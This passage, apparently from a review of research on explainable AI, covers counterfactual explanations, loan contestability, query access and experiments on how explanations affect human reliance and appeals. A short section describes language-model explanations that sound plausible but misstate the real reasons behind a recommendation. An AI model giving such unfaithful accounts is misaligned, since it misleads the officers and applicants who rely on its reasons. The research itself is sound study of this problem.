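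According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the usual explanations reach only these weaker levels. People find fault with an explanation by comparing it with their own rules of thumb, such as the rule that similar applicants should receive the same decision. A counterfactual can reveal a breach of that rule. The researchers used a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants to train a decision tree, which refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. There is no obvious reason why asking for 38 more would make the applicant a better risk.

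The example illustrates such a conflict but doesn't show how often a real lender's model would produce one. The researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and they let the tree grow without limit so that it would overfit the training data. The tree classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while calling everyone in the dataset a good risk would be correct for 70%.

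Even a conflict this clear does not show which of the two decisions is wrong. The tree's refusal of the smaller loan may have been correct and its approval of the larger one a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented example in which applicants have a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the threshold is 0.5. The lender's model estimates 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so its estimates rise to 1 at x = 0.5 and then fall.

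An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused a loan. A very similar applicant, at 0.26, gets an estimate of 0.52 and is given one. The first applicant is right to think that they deserve the same decision, but both should have been refused. The mistake she has found is the loan to the second applicant.

Another rule of thumb is that an improvement, such as a higher income, should never count against an applicant. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's outputs around one case, can reveal a breach of this rule, but the result proves even less. At x = 0.6 in the invented model, a higher x lowers the estimate when it should raise it, so the estimates are wrong. But the lender correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so the fault affects no decision in that range.

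The last method, Anchors, finds conditions that almost always settle the model's decision for similar cases, such as a long loan and a low bank balance leading to refusal. An applicant might object that her ample savings are reason enough to approve her. Here the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues is less convincing. If her rule about savings is correct and she has the savings, then the refusal was wrong in her own case, not just in a similar one. Their counterexample avoids this by using an applicant at 0.55 and a rule that covers only applicants below 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply to that applicant. Still, her argument depends on her own rule. She could make the same argument without seeing the anchor, and she would have to persuade the lender that ample savings are sufficient.

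The ranking of the levels also assumes that the lender's data are correct, which matters a great deal to Ruth. Without that assumption, a wrong decision doesn't imply an error in the model. If a figure in the file is wrong, the lender can refuse someone it should have approved even when the model is right about every possible applicant. Ruth could compare many explanations with her intuitions and find no conflict, because a higher income, a lower debt and more years in the job all raise her score, as they should.

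### Evidence that could change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a lender's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number that starts training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person.

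Suppose that a lender trains 100 equally good models, and that 30 of them approve an applicant and 70 refuse her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. At least 30 are wrong in either case, so a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 0.30 chance of being wrong:

P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

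The bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows which one the lender will get, so it doesn't show that there is at least a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong. The lender already has its model, and that model refused her. It and the other 69 models that refuse her are either all right or all wrong, and the probability of either can't be worked out from the count alone. The bound would also be 0.30 if the lender were using one of the 30 models that approve her.

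The count shows that an arbitrary choice may have decided her case. The lender cannot defend the refusal just by citing its model's accuracy, because 30 equally accurate models would have approved the loan. This seems a good reason for a person to review the file, and so would meet the triggering standard that Huang and Grote adopt. It is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, especially when most of the models would also refuse the loan.

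Agreement among the models does not prove that they are right, either. If all 100 refused Ruth, the bound would be zero, but they would all have used the same false debt. For this result, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the data are correct and that the models are a random sample of those the development process could produce. A lender that instead trained 100 near-copies of its own model would find little disagreement.

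The second kind of evidence, wrong input values, is the one that fits Ruth's case. If she can prove that her recorded features are wrong, and the lender's model approves her with the correct ones, the refusal is epistemically contestable, provided the model is sound. The lender can reject this argument only by casting doubt on its own model.

Ruth needs both parts of the proof. If she actually owed £5,000 and the file showed £10,000, correcting the file would raise her score only to 85, and she would still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that lenders tell each applicant which personal information they used and let the applicant run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

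The third kind of evidence consists of facts missing from the model's inputs. A student flagged for cheating by a detection system might produce early drafts or a version history of her essay. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence and defend its use with the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that decisions based on more features will, on average, include no more normative errors than decisions based on fewer. The proof counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally, which suits a threshold of 0.5. A lender with a stricter threshold treats wrongful approvals as worse than wrongful refusals, so extra evidence should reduce the total cost of its mistakes but not necessarily their number.

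The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to explain why it makes repayment more likely, and the two sides end up negotiating. The applicant may also have no such evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant whose known circumstances all count against repayment, but who will later win the lottery and repay.

### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

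Huang and Grote list ways in which a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would give the person enough evidence to demand a review. They are most hopeful about cases of discrimination. One example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers screened out after personality tests. His case depended on the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have needed to show that his condition had lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual about race may be enough on its own to contest a decision, for example if an employer's system rejected someone but would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant.

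A counterfactual is direct evidence of what a decision depended on, so it can support a complaint that the decision depended on something it should not have, such as race. This is compatible with the more pessimistic results of Freiesleben and colleagues, because they deliberately set discrimination aside. A counterfactual gives much weaker support to a complaint that the lender misjudged whether the applicant would repay. Even in cases of discrimination, a system may not use race but rely on a stand-in for it, such as a postcode, and changing the recorded race would then reveal nothing.

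The applicant also has to receive the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote describe a system that would still reject a woman if only her race were changed to white or only her sex to male, but would accept her if both were changed. To rule out discrimination, somebody would have to test changes to several characteristics at once as well as to each one alone. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 ways, singly or together. An employer that chooses which result to disclose could pick a true but harmless one, such as a lack of work experience. Huang and Grote argue that the person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that would have changed the decision, even if a smaller change would also have done so.

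Counterfactuals are less helpful when a model is accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern makes sense for most people, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to challenge, but he can use it only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. His case also depends on his thalassemia, which overrides the evidence from his diet and was missing from the model's data.

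Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for dealing with mistakes in the data, as in Aisha's mortgage application, because nobody can ensure that she receives one about the incorrect figure. They recommend that the bank instead confirm its record with her and rerun the application if anything is wrong.

### Letting applicants question the model

For the harder cases, both papers propose letting people test the model with inputs they choose. Huang and Grote would allow a limited number of queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. Stewart, who also compiled the 168 legal cases examined later, proposes a more detailed scheme called "counterfactual interrogation" in *Beyond Explanation* (2026). Under this scheme the person affected decides what to ask, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses what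 to reveal.

Under Stewart's scheme, someone who receives an adverse decision has 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She can submit up to 50 altered versions of her case, and the organisation must run them on the same version of the model that made the decision. It returns scores and rankings but not the workings of the model. Any of four results would give her grounds for an appeal:

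- A change that should not matter reverses the outcome.
- It moves her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking.
- It moves her by more than 5 points when she is already within 10 points of the threshold.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart illustrates this with Maria, who is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This obliges the employer to justify the difference, though it does not get her the job. An adjudicator then decides whether the two applications really were equivalent.

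Ruth would need only one query. If she entered her true income, debt and years in the job, the system would return 100 points and an approval, and she would know that something in her file was wrong without guessing what. This works only if she can enter all the values herself. If the system let her change one item at a time and took the rest from her file, every test of her income would still include the false debt. People with other complaints would have a harder time. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache, who knows his own habits better than anyone but cannot tell which are relevant until a doctor asks. Queries would not have helped Yaojun at all if the model had no input for thalassemia.

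Lenders have reasons to resist, since applicants could use the answers to game the system and competitors could use them to copy it. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a model's decision boundary, which may be true of a model with hundreds of inputs but not of a simple one. Anyone who knew that Ruth's lender used a weighted sum of three inputs could recover the entire rule from four scores. People could also pool their queries, so 20 refused applicants would have 1,000 between them.

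Disclosure would do more harm where applicants can easily manipulate the inputs. A lender that checks payslips loses little if applicants learn that income counts for two points per thousand pounds. The theoretical study of strategic users described earlier found that firms may even gain from disclosure. Huang and Grote add that well-off people can usually make better use of this knowledge, which could increase inequality. In areas such as fraud detection, Stewart would give people access only through licensed representatives.

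Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud by carmakers and proposes unannounced audits, compulsory records of any difference between test and live processing, and penalties.

Repeated queries can threaten privacy by revealing sensitive information, possibly about the people whose records the lender used to train the model. Methods exist to limit this, but they too require a cap on queries, and a lower cap makes an applicant less likely to find what she needs. Huang and Grote think this trade-off should depend on how much is at stake in the decision.

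Trade secrets are harder to weigh because usually only the lender knows how much disclosure would harm it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that query access may expose proprietary information and that training many models would be a burden, but reply that if a lender cannot give people the means to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate those decisions.

Stewart expects the running costs to be modest, partly because only about 4% of American consumers with active credit dispute their records each year, at a cost of $5 to $10 per dispute. But checking a disputed record is simpler than maintaining old versions of a model for people to test. Stewart also cites the testing of landlords for discrimination, which the United States has had since 1968 without the feared abuse. Trained testers from civil rights organisations do that work, however, and Stewart concedes that most people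 would probably need professional help to test an algorithm too.

Ruth's lender could avoid nearly all of these drawbacks by listing her recorded income, debt and years in the job in the refusal letter. She would see the debt at once, and all the letter would reveal about the model is which inputs it uses. Query access is easier to justify for someone like Maria, whose file is correct and who suspects that the system is counting her age against her.

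## A lending experiment: do explanations help people reject wrong AI advice?

Unlike Ruth and Maria, a loan officer can overrule an AI system's recommendation before anyone sends the applicant a letter. If explanations lead to more appropriate reliance, so that officers reject only the wrong recommendations, applicants could gain from explanations they never see.

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on how explanations affect people in roughly this position. In one, laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers, and in the other, property professionals estimated the prices of flats.

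### The investment game

The 607 participants in the lending experiment all played the investor in a game. An investor and a borrower each start with 10 units of money. If the investor keeps her money, both end with 10. If she invests, the borrower has 30 units and can either repay her, which leaves both with 20, or keep everything, which leaves her with nothing. If she thinks the borrower will repay with probability p, her expected return is 20p units if she invests and 10 if she refuses, so investing pays more on average when p is above 0.5.

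The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay. They had taken part in a field study from 2016 to 2019, in which they played for money and chose what they would do if somebody invested in them. According to the online appendix, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz had 1,104 usable records from that study. They trained a model on 1,054 and kept the other 50 people as borrowers for the game. Because these 50 decisions were already recorded, the researchers knew which refusals were wrong. They paid the investors according to the results of randomly chosen rounds.

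Before each decision, the investor saw ten facts about the borrower: sex, whether the borrower had older or younger siblings, and scores for patience, competitiveness and five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness. The researchers chose unfamiliar criteria so that people would not arrive with strong opinions about them. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also makes the task less like bank lending, where loan officers already have views about criteria such as debt.

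Investors first made ten decisions without help. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with a prediction from the model, which used the same ten facts. Of the investors, 306 saw only a prediction that the borrower would or would not repay. The other 301 also saw a LIME feature attribution, shown as a coloured bar beside each fact. A green bar meant that the fact counted towards repayment, a red bar meant that it counted against, and longer bars meant stronger effects. Finally, everyone decided again about the first ten borrowers, in a new order and without the AI. Investors were not told that these were the same borrowers, and they did not learn any results until the end.

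The borrowers' only part in this was their original choice. They could not see the bars or object to a refusal, so only the investor could correct a wrong prediction.

### Good advice rejected

The two groups began level and then moved apart. The table shows how often they made the decision that earned them more money.

| Group | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
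| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

With the AI, investors who saw only the prediction improved by 2.8 percentage points, while those who also saw explanations got worse by 3.2 points. Bauer and colleagues report the gap between the groups at this stage as 8.9%, which is the 5.6-point difference divided by 63.1. This gap was statistically significant, as was the gap after investors no longer had the AI.

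Much of the harm occurred in decisions about highly competitive borrowers, who tended to get a long red bar for that trait. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, investors with explanations overruled it in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for investors without them. In these cases, investors with explanations made the right decision 53.5% of the time, against 78.9% for the other group. These figures imply that nearly all of these borrowers repaid, so almost every refusal was a mistake.

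The explanations therefore made people more willing to overrule the AI, but on the wrong occasions. One reason may be that investors counted the borrower's competitiveness twice. The model had already allowed for it when it predicted repayment, so an investor who refused because of the red bar was counting it against the borrower again. Investors who saw explanations did not think the AI was less accurate. They guessed that it was right 71.8% of the time, and the other group guessed 70.6%, both close to the true figure of 69.3%.

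That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly 80% of the borrowers repaid, so an investor who lent to everyone would have done better than both groups and the model. On the paper's figures, out of 100 borrowers the model would have predicted repayment for about 62 and been right for about 55 of them. It would have warned against the other 38, and roughly 24 of those warnings would have been wrong. Most of the bad advice was a warning against someone who would have repaid, so to reject it, an investor would have had to ignore many of the warnings.

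The paper breaks down overruled advice only for predictions of repayment, so it doesn't show directly how investors treated false warnings of default. But investors who saw explanations as well as predictions wrongly refused more borrowers overall. They turned down 42.5% of those who would have repaid, compared with 35.4% for investors who saw only predictions.

### How the bars changed what people looked at

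Bauer and colleagues could not observe how much a trait mattered to an investor, so they estimated it from her decisions. For example, if investors lend to 70% of patient borrowers and 50% of impatient ones who are otherwise alike, patience carries some weight in their decisions. The researchers estimated these weights for both groups before, during and after the AI's help. They then compared the change in one group with the change in the other to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions. They drew no conclusions about four of the ten borrower traits, because only one of the groups had given them significant weight at the start.

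Predictions alone made investors pay less attention to the borrower's traits. The estimated weights on the traits shrank by 63.6% on average, although the change was statistically significant for only three of them. Explanations drew attention back to the traits and shifted their weights in the direction of the bars. The weight on competitiveness rose by 240% and the weight on patience by 94.6%, while the weight on agreeableness fell by 44.7%. Investors had relied most on agreeableness in the first ten decisions, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the predictions. Investors with explanations also gave 26.8% less weight to the prediction itself.

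Once the AI was gone, investors who had seen only predictions went back to their original way of deciding. Those who had seen explanations kept some of what they had learned. The explanations still raised the weight they gave to competitiveness by 148.6% and to patience by 59.4%. But they again gave agreeableness as much weight as before, although the explanations had shown that it hardly mattered to the model.

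The investors seem to have kept the lessons that matched what they already believed. Before they used the AI, they had lent to 56.3% of the most competitive borrowers and 69.5% of the others, so they already distrusted competitive people. They had little reason to, since 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 79.8% of the rest. Afterwards, the group that had seen explanations lent to only 44.7% of the most competitive borrowers, while the group that had seen only predictions lent to 54.7%. The investors apparently took a red bar, which shows how the model arrived at its estimate, as a fact about competitive people.

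When an applicant asks a bank to reconsider her case without the computer, an officer who has spent months reading the system's explanations may still apply the patterns learned from them.

### Experts and the beliefs they already held

The property experiment measured people's beliefs directly. In it, 153 professionals with an average of 13.8 years in the industry estimated asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. One group worked without help, another saw a model's price predictions, and a third also saw SHAP values, which gave each feature's contribution in euros. Before and after this stage, everyone used sliders to show how much they thought each feature raised or lowered the price.

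The professionals who saw explanations changed these beliefs by €299 on average, while the other two groups changed theirs by about €165. Bauer and colleagues describe the change as a weighted average:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Suppose an agent thinks a balcony adds €200 per square metre, and the explanations show €600. If a, the weight on her original belief, is 0.75, her new belief is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 600 = €300. In the experiment, explanations pulled the professionals' beliefs towards the displayed values by about 25 percentage points, or about a quarter of the way.

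People changed their beliefs more when the explanation agreed with them. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the person's belief, for example if the person believed that a balcony raises the price and the explanation also showed a positive effect. The estimated effect on beliefs was 0.47 for confirming explanations and 0.30 for conflicting ones. For confidently held beliefs, the estimates were 0.45 and 0.15, respectively. For less confident beliefs, the difference was not statistically significant.

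Bauer and colleagues conclude that this is confirmation bias, because someone who updated her beliefs by the rules of probability would not weigh evidence by whether she liked it. This seems a little too strict. An agent with many years' experience may reasonably doubt a system that contradicts something she knows well, and an officer must be able to do the same to reject wrong advice. The lending experiment is stronger evidence of harm because the belief that grew stronger there was false.

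The professionals finally estimated, without help, the price of one flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. For a flat in a district with few Green voters, the average estimate was €4,752 in the group that had never had help, €5,141 in the group that had seen predictions and €3,140 in the group that had seen explanations. With many Green voters, the averages were €5,231, €4,600 and €6,092 in the same order, though the evidence for this second difference is weaker. The people who had seen explanations were applying a pattern from Frankfurt and Cologne to a city the model had never covered. This changed their estimates but did not make them significantly less accurate.

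### Thirty-three studies together

A single game with odd criteria and no feedback could easily be unrepresentative. Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between set answers, and separate groups worked with and without explanations. The results are standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

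| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| *The second comparison, by risk of bias* | | |
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| *The second comparison, by type of explanation* | | |
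| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People did clearly better with an explained AI than on their own, but nearly all of that gain seems to come from the AI's predictions. If accuracy had a spread of 10 points, adding explanations to an AI would raise it by less than one point. The loss in the lending experiment was therefore unusual, as a large gain would have been.

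Even the small average gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, among other things, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly, had excluded participants afterwards, or might have reported only some of their results. The risk was low for 17 studies and high for four, and there were some concerns about the other 12. The riskier the studies, the more the explanations appeared to help. Without the high-risk studies, the effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer statistically significant. The result for the studies with some concerns is hard to interpret because Haag reports a p value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero, which cannot both be right. The pattern didn't appear in the comparison with no support, where the low-risk studies had the larger effect.

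Haag found no significant difference between the three types of explanation (p = 0.49) and concludes that the type does not systematically affect performance. The evidence is fairly precise for feature attributions. For counterfactuals, the interval runs from a modest harm to a modest benefit, so they could still be better or worse than attributions. The result does not support confidently advising designers to choose one type over another to make people more accurate.

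The meta-analysis also measures only the share of right answers, which doesn't separate the rejection of bad advice from the rejection of good advice.

### Giving up a right answer

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), count the two kinds of change separately. In a negative consultation, a person first judges correctly but then adopts a wrong recommendation. In a positive consultation, a person first judges wrongly but then adopts a correct one. If a loan officer thought Aisha should get her mortgage but changed his mind because the system recommended refusal based on the false 46%, that would be a negative consultation. If he had wanted to refuse her all along, it would not count as one, even though his decision would still have matched the wrong recommendation.

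Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The model the researchers trained for the task was right 98% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so they altered some of its input data until half of its recommendations were wrong. SHAP explanations were shown to 102 participants and not to the other 98, and nobody was told how well they were doing. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning had been, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

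On average, each person made about one negative consultation and 0.6 positive ones, so people lost more right answers than they gained by consulting the AI. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to relate participants' impressions to these changes of mind. Its coefficients show the strength and direction of each link.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → finding the AI transparent | 0.192 |
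| Finding it transparent → trusting its competence | 0.796 |
| Finding it transparent → holding it responsible | 0.664 |
| Trusting its competence → negative consultations | 0.265 |
| Holding it responsible → negative consultations | 0.327 |
| Finding it transparent → negative consultations, directly | −0.255 |

Perceived transparency is linked to negative consultations, in which people give up right answers, in two opposite ways. At a given level of trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But they also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, both of which were linked to giving up more. The indirect link through trust is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211, and the one through responsibility is 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. Together they outweigh the direct benefit, so greater perceived transparency went with more negative consultations overall,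 with a total link of 0.173. Perceived transparency had a similar total link with positive consultations, at 0.174, although neither trust nor responsibility was significantly linked to them.

These results concern people's impression of transparency. The evidence that the explanations themselves increased negative consultations is weak. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making negative consultations was 0.105, which could well be chance in a sample of 200. In the statistical model, the explanations' influence through perceived transparency is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03.

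The direction of causation is also uncertain. Participants gave their ratings after finishing all 12 tasks, so those who had often followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it must have been competent or responsible for the result. The researchers randomly assigned participants to explanations but not to levels of trust in the AI, so the random assignment doesn't resolve this uncertainty.

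### Why people accept wrong advice, and when explanations helped

The most direct proposal is that people read an explanation as a sign of competence, whether or not the reasons it gives are good. The car experiment fits this, since it found a strong link between perceived transparency and trust. In the lending experiment, however, explanations did not change people's estimate of the AI's accuracy, and they made people less inclined to follow its predictions of repayment. An explanation may impress someone who mainly notices that it exists, while someone who studies its details may find a reason to disagree.

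Another possible reason is that people save effort. Matschak and colleagues point out that someone who makes many similar decisions, each with little at stake and no feedback, has few reasons to examine every recommendation. People think harder when they expect to have to justify a decision, so holding the AI responsible gives them even less reason to check its advice. Matschak and colleagues did not measure effort, so this remains an interpretation. The result on responsibility is still worrying for applicants. If the officer sees a refusal as the system's doing, Aisha may find that nobody at the bank feels obliged to defend or correct it.

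People may examine an explanation closely and still use it mainly to confirm what they already thought. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this is because being proved right is pleasant and admitting an error is uncomfortable. They imagine recruiters who believe that women are less productive and who sometimes see an explanation in which being female counts against an applicant. These recruiters would become surer of their belief, while colleagues who don't share it would probably ignore the same explanation. A woman's chances would then depend more than before on who read her application.

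Explanations did help under some conditions. In the property experiment, professionals who were unsure of their beliefs learned from explanations whether or not the explanations matched those beliefs. Haag argues that an explanation has to suit the task, an idea called cognitive fit. Haag cites a study of medical images by Herm (2023), in which explanations of why the system had reached a result were associated with less mental effort and better performance than more elaborate kinds. Haag also cites Carton and colleagues (2020), who found that highlighting the words that mattered did not help people notice when a system had misjudged whether an online comment was toxic. Cognitive fit could plausibly explain such differences, but Haag's meta-analysis did not test it.

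Matschak and colleagues propose that designers could state where explanations are likely to be imprecise, remind users that the final decision is theirs, make them justify any change of mind, and have them record their own judgment before seeing the AI's explanation. The car experiment did not test these safeguards. It did have to establish people's first judgments to count changes of mind, and participants still gave up about one right answer each, so recording a first judgment may help but is evidently not enough. The officer also has no way of seeing the mistake in Aisha's file, and none of these safeguards would reveal it.

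### Explanations written by language models

LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from a model's inputs and outputs. A bank could instead have a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, write the officer a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph is faithful if it describes what produced the recommendation, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Suppose the system recommended refusing Aisha because of her debt ratio, but the paragraph gave her small deposit as the reason. The officer might find this sensible, and would then check her deposit instead of the false debt.

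Calculated explanations can be unfaithful too. Bauer and colleagues note that small changes to the inputs can produce quite different attributions for the same prediction, and someone could exploit this to hide a model's bias. But an auditor can at least repeat the fixed procedure that produced an attribution. To check a written explanation, the officer would have to edit the deposit in the file, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changed.

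These experiments do not show whether readers can tell a faithful written explanation from a merely plausible one. Haag's comparison of explanation types covers attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and Matschak and colleagues list natural-language explanations among the forms to test next. The property experiment gives some reason for pessimism. Professionals with confident beliefs were much more willing to accept an explanation that matched those beliefs, and such a match is a large part of what makes an explanation plausible. A direct test would give people equally fluent paragraphs, some with the model's real reasons and some with invented ones, and count how often each kind led them to give up a right answer.

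## Loan refusals and court rulings: do explanations make people more or less likely to appeal?

Unlike a loan officer, an applicant or litigant who doubts a decision has to appeal, and she must decide whether that is worth the trouble before she knows if she is right. An explanation could make her more likely to appeal by showing her a mistake, or less likely by persuading her that the decision was sound. Researchers have studied this by asking people to read about a refusal, or to imagine receiving one, and varying the information that comes with it.

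### Kim's refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, who applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank asks for ten pieces of information, including income, credit score and number of dependents, and emails Kim a refusal a few hours later. The researchers varied four parts of the story and gave each participant one of the 24 possible versions at random:

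- **Explanation:** Some participants saw only the list of information the bank had requested. The others also saw how much each item had counted for or against Kim, and which changes would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight:** The system either decided alone or passed the case to a bank employee when its confidence was low.
- **Contestability:** Kim had no way to contest a refusal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide again using the original information.
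- **Stakes:** Kim wanted the loan to buy a house or to go on holiday.

Yurrita and colleagues chose this combination of feature attribution and counterfactual after showing 58 other people five kinds of explanation. When they picked the kinds that would best help someone contest a refusal, 29% of the participants' choices went to the combination, 21% to the attribution alone and 17% to the counterfactual alone. This preference fits Ruth's case, in which a list of her recorded figures would have exposed the false debt but the counterfactual did not. However, the participants were only giving their opinions and did not have to find a mistake.

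In the main experiment, participants rated two kinds of fairness on scales from −3 to 3. Informational fairness is the judgment that someone received adequate and truthful reasons, and procedural fairness is the judgment that the process was fair. The researchers reported the results as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after they set aside the variation due to the other factors:

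partial η² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Explanations raised informational fairness, with a partial η² of 0.22, equivalent to a gap of about one standard deviation between two groups of equal size. This is far larger than the average accuracy gain of 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis, though the two figures concern different people and outcomes.

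The right to contest raised procedural fairness, with a partial η² of 0.14. Human oversight had no detectable effect (partial η² below 0.01), and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The oversight was fairly weak, since the employee looked only at cases the system was unsure about. Of the 267 participants, 75 asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. The stakes made no detectable difference to any of these effects.

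Participants' overall fairness ratings were also more closely linked to procedural fairness than to informational fairness. Each additional point for procedural fairness went with an overall rating about 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness. A bank that wanted customers to feel fairly treated might therefore gain more by offering an appeal than by explaining its refusals.

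But participants did not think that an appeal gave Kim much power. Yurrita and colleagues looked separately at the statements that made up the procedural score, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The right to contest had by far its largest effect on the statement about whether the decision could be corrected, which comes close to asking whether an appeal exists. The average ratings of Kim's voice and influence remained negative even with an appeal:

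| What Kim could do after a refusal | Voice in the process | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person to decide again | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Feeling fairly treated is therefore different from being able to win an appeal, and the difference is clearer when someone has a specific complaint. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect on perceived procedural fairness, but one would be more useful to Aisha. If she could send new information, she could prove that she had paid off her car loan, and the system could reassess her with a ratio of 34%. A different person reviewing the original file would see the same 46% and probably refuse her again. Maria, who suspects that a hiring system counts her age against her, would need someone else to decide, because the same system would probably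 give her the same score.

Yurrita and colleagues also expected explanations to change how much the right to contest mattered, but they found no such interaction. In an earlier experiment, which they partly replicated, explanations had led people to question how a lender used certain factors. They suggest that their result may differ partly because they removed gender, a legally protected characteristic, from the lender's criteria. Participants generally thought the remaining criteria were sound. An explanation may therefore encourage people to object mainly when it shows them something objectionable, although comparing two experiments provides only weak evidence for this.

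The researchers told the story about Kim rather than the participants because people tend to judge a process as fairer when they like its result. This makes the explanation's effect easier to isolate, but it also means that nobody in the experiment felt the disappointment of being refused a loan. Participants did not say whether they would have appealed in Kim's place, and they could not tell from the story whether the refusal was correct.

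### Who should review the decision

Lyons and colleagues followed their work on administrative law with a 2022 experiment that compared several review processes. As Yurrita and colleagues summarise it, participants considered a review fairest when it let them add new information, because this gave them a voice. When participants had to choose between features, they cared more about the kind of review and how long it took than about whether the reviewer was human or automated.

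Yurrita and colleagues found no such preference for adding information, perhaps because each participant saw only one process and had nothing to compare it with. They also say their negative ratings for voice contradict the earlier result, but both could be true. The option to send new information raised the voice rating by about one point, so people could prefer that option and still think it gave Kim too little say.

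The loan experiment cannot isolate the effect of a human reviewer, because one of its two kinds of appeal allowed new information but kept the original decision maker, while the other brought in a new person but allowed no new information. Participants rated the appeal to a new person as more ethical, and 47 of the 267 wanted Kim to be able to discuss or negotiate the decision with a human. The same number, though not necessarily the same people, liked the speed of a process without humans.

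People seem to want a human reviewer partly because they expect a human to examine the case more carefully. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The preference for human judges appeared to depend mainly on beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. In the car experiment described earlier, people who saw an AI recommendation gave up more right answers than they gained. These beliefs may therefore be mistaken, since a human reviewer who can see the system's original recommendation might do the same.

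### An imagined court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked directly about appeals. According to UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation.

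On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Explanations raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22. Affective trust, or emotional confidence in the process, rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

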